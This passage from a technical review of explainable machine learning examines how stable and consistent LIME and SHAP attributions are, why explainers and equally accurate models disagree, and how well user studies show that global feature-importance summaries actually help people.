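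The artificial data had eight features. A decision tree divided it into six regions, each with a different set of three features that determined the label. LIME's choices varied between runs, but for several regions it kept selecting the features that the tree used to divide the data instead of those that determined the label there. For one region, LIME recovered much of the local signal when its altered copies were made ten times closer to the original, which more runs with the original setting would not have achieved.

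The three local features are the right answer for the data, but LIME was explaining a random forest trained on that data. The forest may itself have relied on the dividing features near those inputs, in which case LIME was partly right.

Versions of SHAP that sample subsets of features are also random. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) found that, for over 25% of the inputs it tested, even the top-ranked feature could not be confirmed at the 5% level. Sampling more subsets reduces this error, but explaining more emails doesn't remove it from mean absolute attribution, because positive and negative errors don't cancel after taking absolute values.

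The difference between two runs of an explainer is also a baseline for judging other changes. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of grouping numerical features into ranges. With five or more ranges, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between two runs on the same data. With three ranges of equal width, SHAP's explanations changed by about 5% of the total attribution, but the top of the ranking stayed the same.

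### Agreement between explainers

To compare two explainers $a$ and $b$, take the $k$ features with the largest absolute attributions from each, $T_a$ and $T_b$. Their feature agreement is the share of features that appear in both lists:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts it only if both attributions have the same sign. Signed rank agreement requires both. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) defines these measures.

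For the spam filter, we can compare the exact attributions with the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as a feature changes. With the same coding of the features as before, the gradient is 0.2 for A, 2.4 for B and 0.5 for C in every email. With $k = 2$, the results are:

| | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Sign agreement | Signed rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
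| Email 5 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both explanations are correct. Email 1 doesn't contain B, so B contributed nothing to its score, but adding B would change the score more than anything else.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them had often seen explanations of the same prediction disagree. Krishna's team then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. On a small network that classified news articles, the rank agreement of the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs divided into segments, LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95. But when features were single pixels, the rank correlation between two of the gradient-based methods was 0.001.

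These results drew attention to the problem, but they describe the models and explainers of 2022, and some of the scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, the researchers compared the top five of only seven features, so two random lists would have a feature agreement of 0.71 on average, and no two lists could score below 0.6. Rank agreement, by contrast, is strict, since inserting one new feature at the top of a list moves all the others down and can reduce the score to 0.

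Of the 14 people who had encountered disagreements between methods at work, seven said they resolved them with personal rules, such as choosing a favorite method, and five said they had no way to resolve them.

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) argues that attribution methods disagree mainly because they measure effects from different baselines. In its example, the outcome is a sum that includes a feature with an average of 2. That feature contributes 2 on average when measured from 0, but 0 on average when measured from its own mean. For a single prediction, changing the baseline can move the feature from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

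In an experiment with networks trained on simulated data with known effects, the correlation between each feature's attributions and its true effects was high both for methods that measure from the average input and for methods based on Shapley values. Plain gradients correlated poorly with the true effects, but they were very good at separating the features that mattered from those that did not.

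Correlation ignores shifts and changes of scale, so it can be perfect even when the rankings differ. In the earlier example of a baseline email containing B, B's attributions under the old and new baselines have a correlation of 1, but their mean absolute value is five times as high under the new one.

The simulations had no interactions or correlated features. When features interact, changing the baseline can do more than add a constant to a column of attributions, as in the $x_1x_2$ example. The result explains some disagreements well, but it doesn't show that most disagreements on real data are harmless.

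### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Two spam filters can make the same predictions for different reasons. Suppose "free" and "winner" always appear together in the available emails, and one filter uses only "free" while the other uses only "winner". Interventional SHAP gives all the credit to "free" in the first filter and to "winner" in the second, and both explanations are right. Averaging them would give each word half the credit, which describes neither filter.

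*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) studied such differences on 24 datasets. It trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression, which is linear, on each dataset. It kept the test samples for which all five models predicted the same class, 68.3% on average, and compared the models' SHAP rankings for each sample. This gave 93,510 pairwise comparisons.

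The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the model pairs. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models, compared with 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. The disagreement often affected the features people look at, since 76.8% of pairs differed in at least one of their top three features.

Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model. A linear model can't represent interactions, so more data won't make its attributions match those of a model that can. The evidence for a gap is strong, but two details weaken the claim that model type alone explains it:

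- In the main control, two XGBoost models (a popular tree-based method) trained on the same data with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. With default settings, XGBoost samples neither rows nor features, so the two were probably the same model.
- The tree-based and linear models used different SHAP algorithms. With LIME on five datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pair fell from 0.26 to 0.08.

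The average correlation between two neural networks was only 0.55, not much higher than the 0.51 between a network and a tree-based model.

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) retrains each model on 100 bootstrap samples of the training data to see how much the attributions vary. The bootstrap of the spam table can't measure the effect of retraining because it changes only which emails are explained.

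To identify unreliable explanations, Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score. For a sample $x$ and $k$ models that predict the same class, it is the average rank correlation $\rho$ over all pairs of models:

$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \rho\bigl(\phi_{M_i}(x), \phi_{M_j}(x)\bigr)$$

Here $\phi_{M_i}(x)$ is the list of SHAP values for model $M_i$. The study computed the score from four models and checked whether the fifth agreed. The fifth model agreed for 89.2% of samples with a score above 0.7 and 34.1% of those with a score below 0.5.

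The score therefore predicts whether another model will give a similar explanation. But Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the thresholds came from the same datasets as the test, so the difference may be smaller on other datasets. Four of the five models were tree-based, so a high score may mostly mean that tree-based models agree with one another.

### What disagreement and stability can show

Exact interventional SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs and the background data. If two models have different values with the same background data, their outputs must differ for some inputs, even if they predict the same class for every sample in the comparison. In the two-word example, the engineer can tell from the disagreement that the filters will react differently once spammers stop using "free".

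Thackshanaramana rejects the objection that different models offer complementary views, on the grounds that their disagreement is concentrated in certain samples. But complementary models would also disagree more on some samples than others, for example where an interaction matters. The study's explanation of the gap predicts this pattern, so the term "Explanation Lottery" makes the disagreement sound more arbitrary than it is.

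Its example from the Adult census data shows why the difference can matter. For people with the same predicted income class, XGBoost relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression relied mainly on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination should examine both explanations separately rather than average them or discard one, because the logistic regression uses sex directly, while XGBoost may use it indirectly through the relationship feature, which distinguishes husbands from wives.

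Agreement, for its part, doesn't make an explanation correct. If $\hat\Phi_j$ is an estimate of the true score $\Phi_j$, its expected squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\Phi_j - \Phi_j)^2\bigr] = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[\hat\Phi_j] - \Phi_j\bigr)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\hat\Phi_j)$$

Repeated runs and resampling estimate the variance but not the squared bias. For example, an explainer that gives every feature the same score every time has no variance, however large its bias.

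Exact attributions can be stable and still be misleading. In the earlier three-by-three grid, the bootstrap interval for the only feature the model needed on the data would be exactly 0 to 0.

Zhang, Song and colleagues similarly relied on stability when they trained a random forest to imitate the COMPAS risk scores. They considered LIME's explanations trustworthy because it selected the same features in repeated runs and for two different defendants. But in their artificial data, LIME had repeatedly selected features that did not determine the label locally. Consistent results for two defendants are a reason to check whether the forest uses race and age, for example by changing those features and running it again.

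Agreement between models has the same limitation. Several classifiers trained on the newsgroup posts could all rely on the header word "Posting", rank it first and get a high reliability score.

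## Whether global summaries help people

A summary can be faithful and stable without helping its reader do any task better. The reader may draw the wrong conclusion from it or need information it doesn't contain. To test whether a summary helps, an experimenter has to decide who will use it, what task they will do, what information they would have without it, and how to score the result.

### Scoring a summary by a task

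The usefulness of a summary can then be written as a difference between two average scores:

$$U = \mathbb{E}[\,s \mid \text{summary}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,s \mid \text{comparison}\,]$$

Here $s$ is the users' score on the task. If $s$ is accuracy and the comparison group gets everything except the explanation, this quantity is the behavioural value that Guo and colleagues measure.

Suppose an engineer has to remove one feature from the spam filter, and the score is the number of emails it then classifies correctly. Removing A leaves 3 correct, removing B leaves 2 and removing C leaves 6, so an engineer who picks at random scores 3.67 on average. Ranking the features by mean absolute attribution gives C, B, A. An engineer who uses this summary to remove the lowest-ranked feature removes A and scores 3, so the summary has a usefulness of −0.67. An engineer who suspects the highest-ranked feature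 removes C and scores 6, which gives the same summary a usefulness of +2.33.

Whether the ranking helps depends just as much on what the engineer could do without it. An engineer who has the labels and can rerun the filter will try all three removals and find C, so the ranking adds nothing. Its usefulness also depends on the task. For the earlier task of protecting one word list from corruption, the ranking gives the right answer, C.

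Experimenters have used several kinds of task. People could get a certain score on each without understanding the model, and a result means little unless we know that score.

| Task | Outcome | Score without any insight |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | Distance between guess and output | That of always guessing the average output |
| Choose the better of two models | Share of people who choose correctly | 50% |
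| Find a fault | Share of people who name a fault the experimenters know about | Share who guess it from the predictions alone |
| Decide when to rely on a prediction | Share of correct predictions accepted and wrong ones rejected | The model's accuracy, by accepting everything |

A weak comparison can make an explanation look better than it is. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which people working with an AI did better than the AI alone. But showing them explanations did not help significantly more than showing them how confident the AI was.

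Even comparing an explanation with no explanation may not be enough to show that its content helps people. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people used an AI to judge whether texts were deceptive. Highlighting words according to LIME improved people's accuracy, but so did highlighting words at random. Random highlights contain no information about the model, so the improvement they produced must have another cause, such as closer reading. Comparing LIME's highlights with random ones would measure what LIME's attributions contribute.

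### Feeling informed and performing better

Many studies ask people whether they understand or trust a model, which is easier than testing them. For example, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) showed 128 people explanatory plots, including SHAP and LIME plots, for seven decision scenarios. Participants saw plots with and without a text about them by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, their ratings of their own understanding rose by 0.35 points and of trust by 0.26, on five-point scales. The gains did not differ between local and global explanations, and people with the least experience of such plots gained the most.

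This is good evidence that the text made people feel better informed, but not that it informed them, because nobody tested whether they could predict the model's output or find a fault in it. A fluent description of a misleading plot might raise both ratings just as much. The experiment also doesn't show what the plots contribute, since participants saw a plot in both conditions. Truss and colleagues found a statistical pathway from the text to trust through perceived understanding, but they acknowledge that they didn't manipulate this understanding or measure it objectively.

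Other work has found that people do not always perform best with the explanations they prefer. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), participants ranked feature-importance maps above decision trees and worked faster with them, but also made significantly more consecutive mistakes. Participants who preferred the maps did not perform best with them.

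Even a study that gives users tasks may not measure how well they perform. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave users eleven tasks in a machine learning tool, including running permutation importance and KernelSHAP. Users passed these two tasks if the tool displayed the explanation and they interpreted it aloud. This criterion checks whether people can operate the software but, as stated, doesn't require their interpretation to be correct.

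### Developers who saw four rankings

Okeson and colleagues studied how experienced developers use global summaries. In the summer of 2020 they interviewed ten people who build machine learning models, including data scientists and doctoral students in medicine, retail and finance. All ten used rankings by mean absolute attribution somewhere in their work, although the interviewers had not planned to ask about them. The developers used the rankings to get an overall sense of a model, check that the top features matched their expectations, choose features for closer study and explain the model to others.

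Some already knew about the weaknesses of these rankings. One called ranking features "somewhat arbitrary" but still found it a helpful check on whether the model relied on reasonable features. Others pointed out that averaging can hide rare features with large effects.

Seven of the ten participants returned for the main study, which lasted about an hour per person. Each looked at two notebooks about the same model, which predicted either income or the risk of death. Both notebooks contained plots of every feature's individual attributions. The first also included the usual ranking, and the second added three more rankings, by range, typical range and frequency in the top three. Participants used each notebook to describe what the model had learned, how they would explain it to someone who doesn't build models, and what they would do next to debug it.

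Five of the seven participants looked for features whose position changed between rankings and tried to find out why. One first listed capital gain among the most influential features, then noticed that it ranked lower by frequency and concluded that a few outliers were raising its average. Another looked into diastolic blood pressure after seeing the ranking by frequency and found a group of patients with values below 20, which are probably missing or mistyped data.

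Three participants did the opposite and looked for features that ranked highly in all four rankings, which made them more confident that these features mattered. This is reasonable protection against an odd choice of formula. But all four rankings came from the same SHAP values, so their agreement can't reveal an error in those values. In the three-by-three grid, for example, all four summaries would give the essential feature a score of 0.

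Participants also became less certain. With the first notebook, most based their description of the model on three to five top features. With the second, one participant no longer knew which ranking to trust, and another said it had "broadened my confidence intervals". Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this, because earlier research had found that even experienced developers trust such tools too much. These developers felt less sure of their understanding while finding probable errors in the data, which is the reverse of the result with the written explanations.

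Several participants worried about the time needed to compare the rankings. One said that developers in industry are often too rushed to explore extra rankings. The participants were seeing the rankings for the first time, so practice might make the comparison faster.

The study is a good source of hypotheses about how summaries help, but it can't measure how much they help. Besides the tiny sample, it has three limitations:

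- Everyone saw the single ranking first. The researchers chose this order to observe people's usual practice, but it means that some discoveries may have come from a second look at the same model. The plots in the first notebook already contained the outliers.
- The notebooks suggested uses for each ranking, such as finding outliers with the range, and participants generally followed these suggestions. The blood pressure discovery is more impressive because the notebook did not suggest using frequency for that purpose.
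- Nobody scored the answers. Greater uncertainty is an improvement only if people were overconfident before, and the study had no measure of that. An experimenter could plant known errors in the data and count how many people find them with one ranking and with four.

### Choosing and repairing a classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues did score people's performance. They asked workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to choose the better of their two classifiers of posts about atheism and Christianity, one that relied on header words and one trained without many of them. The second is the better choice because it performs better on web pages, although the first is more accurate on the newsgroup posts.

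Each worker saw six documents, with side-by-side explanations of at most six words for both classifiers' predictions. The experiment had four versions, with 100 workers each. The explanations came from either LIME or a greedy method that removes words until the prediction changes. The documents were selected either at random or by submodular pick, which uses LIME's global importance scores to cover as many important words as possible.

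Workers were good at choosing the better classifier in all four versions. They did much better with submodular pick than with random documents, and better with LIME than with the greedy method. The comparison between submodular pick and random documents is the most relevant to global summaries, because workers in both groups saw the same type of explanation. It suggests that a global score can help people by directing them to informative examples, but it doesn't test whether they would benefit from seeing the scores themselves.

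No group chose without explanations, so the experiment doesn't measure exactly how much the explanations helped. Still, a worker with no information would be right half the time, and workers probably couldn't have worked out from the documents alone which classifier relied on headers. Ribeiro and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on newsgroup data without noticing its serious problems.

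In the second experiment, workers tried to improve the worse classifier by marking words it should not use. Each worker saw ten documents, each with ten highlighted words. Ten workers took part in the first round, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately on each worker's choices. Five new workers then examined each of the ten resulting classifiers, which produced 50 more classifiers, and a last round produced 250.

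Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers didn't know those pages existed. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so an improved classifier took just under 11 minutes of work. Submodular pick again did better than random selection. Workers who used it removed more words (200 on average, compared with 157), which may account for part of its advantage.

This is some of the best evidence that explanations are useful, because the experiment measured accuracy on new data rather than opinions. But workers might also have removed "Posting" and "Host" if they had seen only a list of the most common words. The task also suited the workers unusually well. Anyone can see that these words have nothing to do with religion, but a shortcut that looks relevant would be much harder to catch.

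The wolf and husky experiment tested whether people could find a fault in a classifier. Before seeing explanations, 12 of the 27 students mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using, and 25 did afterwards. Three independent evaluators judged the students' written reasons, so this is a better measure than reported trust, although the lack of a comparison group affects both.

### Guessing what a model will predict

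*Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* tested a summary that describes groups of samples. Its method, MAME, fits a LIME-style linear model for every sample, but fits them all together and adds a penalty for differences between them:

$$\beta \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\lVert \theta_i - \theta_j \rVert$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the list of coefficients for sample $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is larger for pairs whose explanations should be similar. When $\beta$ is 0, every sample has its own explanation. As $\beta$ grows, explanations merge into larger and larger groups, until one explanation covers the whole dataset.

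Thirty data scientists from three companies acted as loan officers. The model was a random forest that used 22 financial features to predict whether an applicant would repay. Participants saw a chart that divided applicants into four groups and showed each group's average feature values, average feature contributions and average predicted chance of repayment. For each of ten applicants, they picked the most similar group and guessed the model's prediction to the nearest 5%.

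The researchers randomly assigned ten people to each of three methods: MAME, four examples from submodular pick, and Two Step, which computes the LIME explanations first and groups them afterwards. Participants using MAME chose the right group for seven of the ten applicants. Those using the other methods averaged fewer than three, close to the 2.5 they would get by guessing.

The mean squared error of participants' guesses about the model's predictions was about 0.036 with MAME, much lower than with the other two methods. The paper calls this very low and concludes that people can quickly understand the model from the chart. But the typical miss was still about 19 percentage points, and how good that is depends on how much the predictions vary. Always answering 50% would give an error of 0.083 if the predictions were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, but only 0.03, lower than the participants'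 error, if they were spread evenly between 20% and 80%.

The study did not include participants who saw only the applicants' features, or only the average prediction. It is therefore good evidence that MAME's chart is easier to use than the other two, but weak evidence that it is better than no chart. The chart also listed the average prediction for each group of applicants, so participants could find the nearest group and copy its number without understanding why the model made that prediction.

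### Whether more trust is a benefit

In a case study from the same paper, an engineer looked at explanations of a model that predicts pump failures in oil wells. Two of the groups contained mainly the same type of pump from different manufacturers, which matched the engineer's experience. According to the paper, this increased the engineer's trust in the model. However, an explanation that misdescribes the model could also increase an expert's trust if it matches what the expert already believes.

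Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested this possibility with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. Participants saw invented explanations of image classifiers and rated each classifier from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). Each explanation highlighted either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant part. It also came with a faithfulness score, such as 0.95 or 0.05, for how often the explanation's simple model roughly matched the classifier's output on altered copies of the image. The researchers told participants that every classifier was 97% accurate.

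In the experiment, each group was expert in some tasks but not in others. Doctors already knew how to tell two lung conditions apart on X-rays, but students did not. The researchers taught only the students to tell male from female monarch butterflies, and taught both groups to tell monarchs from a similar species. The table gives the average change in the recommendation for the two tasks in which only one group had expertise. An asterisk marks results the paper counts as significant.

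| Participants | Relevant part highlighted: faithful explanation | Relevant part highlighted: unfaithful explanation | Higher faithfulness: relevant part | Higher faithfulness: irrelevant part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays (experts) | 1.81* | 1.11* | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students, butterfly sexes (experts) | 1.50* | 1.05* | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Students, X-rays (laypeople) | 0.23 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
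| Doctors, butterfly sexes (laypeople) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80* |

Experts cared whether the explanation matched what they knew. On the two butterfly species, where both groups were experts, they responded in the same way. One doctor wrote that the highlighted regions were "more important than any F value stats", referring to the faithfulness scores.

The paper's other conclusion, that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, has much weaker support. Only one of the four tests was significant, and the students barely responded to either property of the X-ray explanations. The paper also gives a significance threshold of 0.0001, but its formula (0.05 divided by 36 tests) gives about 0.0014, and the results marked as significant are consistent with that higher threshold.

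Experts are sometimes right to consider which region an explanation highlights. If a faithful explanation shows that a classifier relies on the wrong part of an X-ray, a doctor has good reason to reject the classifier. But an unfaithful explanation reveals almost nothing about the model, so the region it highlights should make little difference to experts' trust. Experts still trusted the model more when an unfaithful explanation highlighted the right region, by 0.95 to 1.47 points across all the tasks (second column of numbers).

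These were invented explanations of single images, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to global summaries, but the risk probably does. The developers Okeson and colleagues interviewed used rankings to check that the top features matched their expectations, and the usual bar chart has no faithfulness score.

More trust can improve decisions even if people learn nothing about when the model is wrong. Let $p$ be the model's accuracy, $h$ the share of its correct predictions that a person accepts, and $m$ the share of its wrong predictions that they accept. In a two-class problem, the person decides correctly with probability

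$$ph + (1-p)(1-m)$$

If an explanation raises both $h$ and $m$ by an amount $\delta$, the person's accuracy changes by $\delta(2p-1)$. For a model that is 90% accurate, accepting 10 percentage points more of both its correct and its wrong predictions adds 8 percentage points to the person's accuracy. Telling people the model's accuracy might have the same effect. For the spam filter, which is right half the time, the gain is 0, and for a worse model it is negative. Even with the 90% accurate model, the increase in trust causes more damage overall if accepting a wrong prediction does ten times as much damage as rejecting a correct one.

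Experimenters should therefore report $h$ and $m$ separately, because an explanation that helps people recognise errors widens the gap between them. Similarly, when people judge whole models, a helpful explanation increases trust in good models and decreases trust in bad ones. An experiment that includes only one kind of model can't measure both effects.

### Comparisons with no explanation

Few controlled experiments, even recent ones, compare giving people a global summary of attributions with giving them no explanation. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine related but somewhat different questions.

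*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) has a suitable comparison group. Some of its 196 participants saw only accuracy percentages, while others also saw visual explanations. But these were both global and local, so the study cannot separate their effects. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) randomly assigned people to different types of explanation or to a control group. It tested counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to get a different prediction. Only those that gave a range of values rather than a single value significantly improved both understanding and trust compared with the control group. This shows that the form of an explanation can decide whether it helps, but it isn't evidence about rankings of features.

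*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports mixed results from older studies. In some, global explanations helped people understand models and avoid trusting them too much. In others, they added work without improving performance. The survey suggests that they help more in tasks where the link between data and prediction is hard to see, such as predicting whether someone will reoffend, and less when people can check a prediction by reading the text it is based on. If so, a ranking of words would be less useful to someone reading one email than to someone deciding whether to deploy the filter. However, the studies differ in many other ways that could also explain this pattern.

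A global summary can also be unsuited to the user's purpose. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts assessed explanations against the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They said that a global SHAP plot for a credit model did not help them understand the decision and could mislead. They also said it lacked information about the customer's own case, and they doubted that an average consumer could use it to exercise their rights. These are opinions, but the objection is sound, because a customer who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what lowered their own score, and an average over all customers doesn't contain that information.

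A fairly simple experiment could test the usual ranking directly. Three groups of engineers would choose which of two models to deploy, using the accuracy figures alone, the figures and the true ranking, or the figures and a shuffled ranking. The experiment would measure the share of each group that chooses the model that does better on new data. Comparing the results for the true and shuffled rankings would show how much of any improvement comes from the ranking's content. The experiment would need about 350 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in that share from 60% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level.
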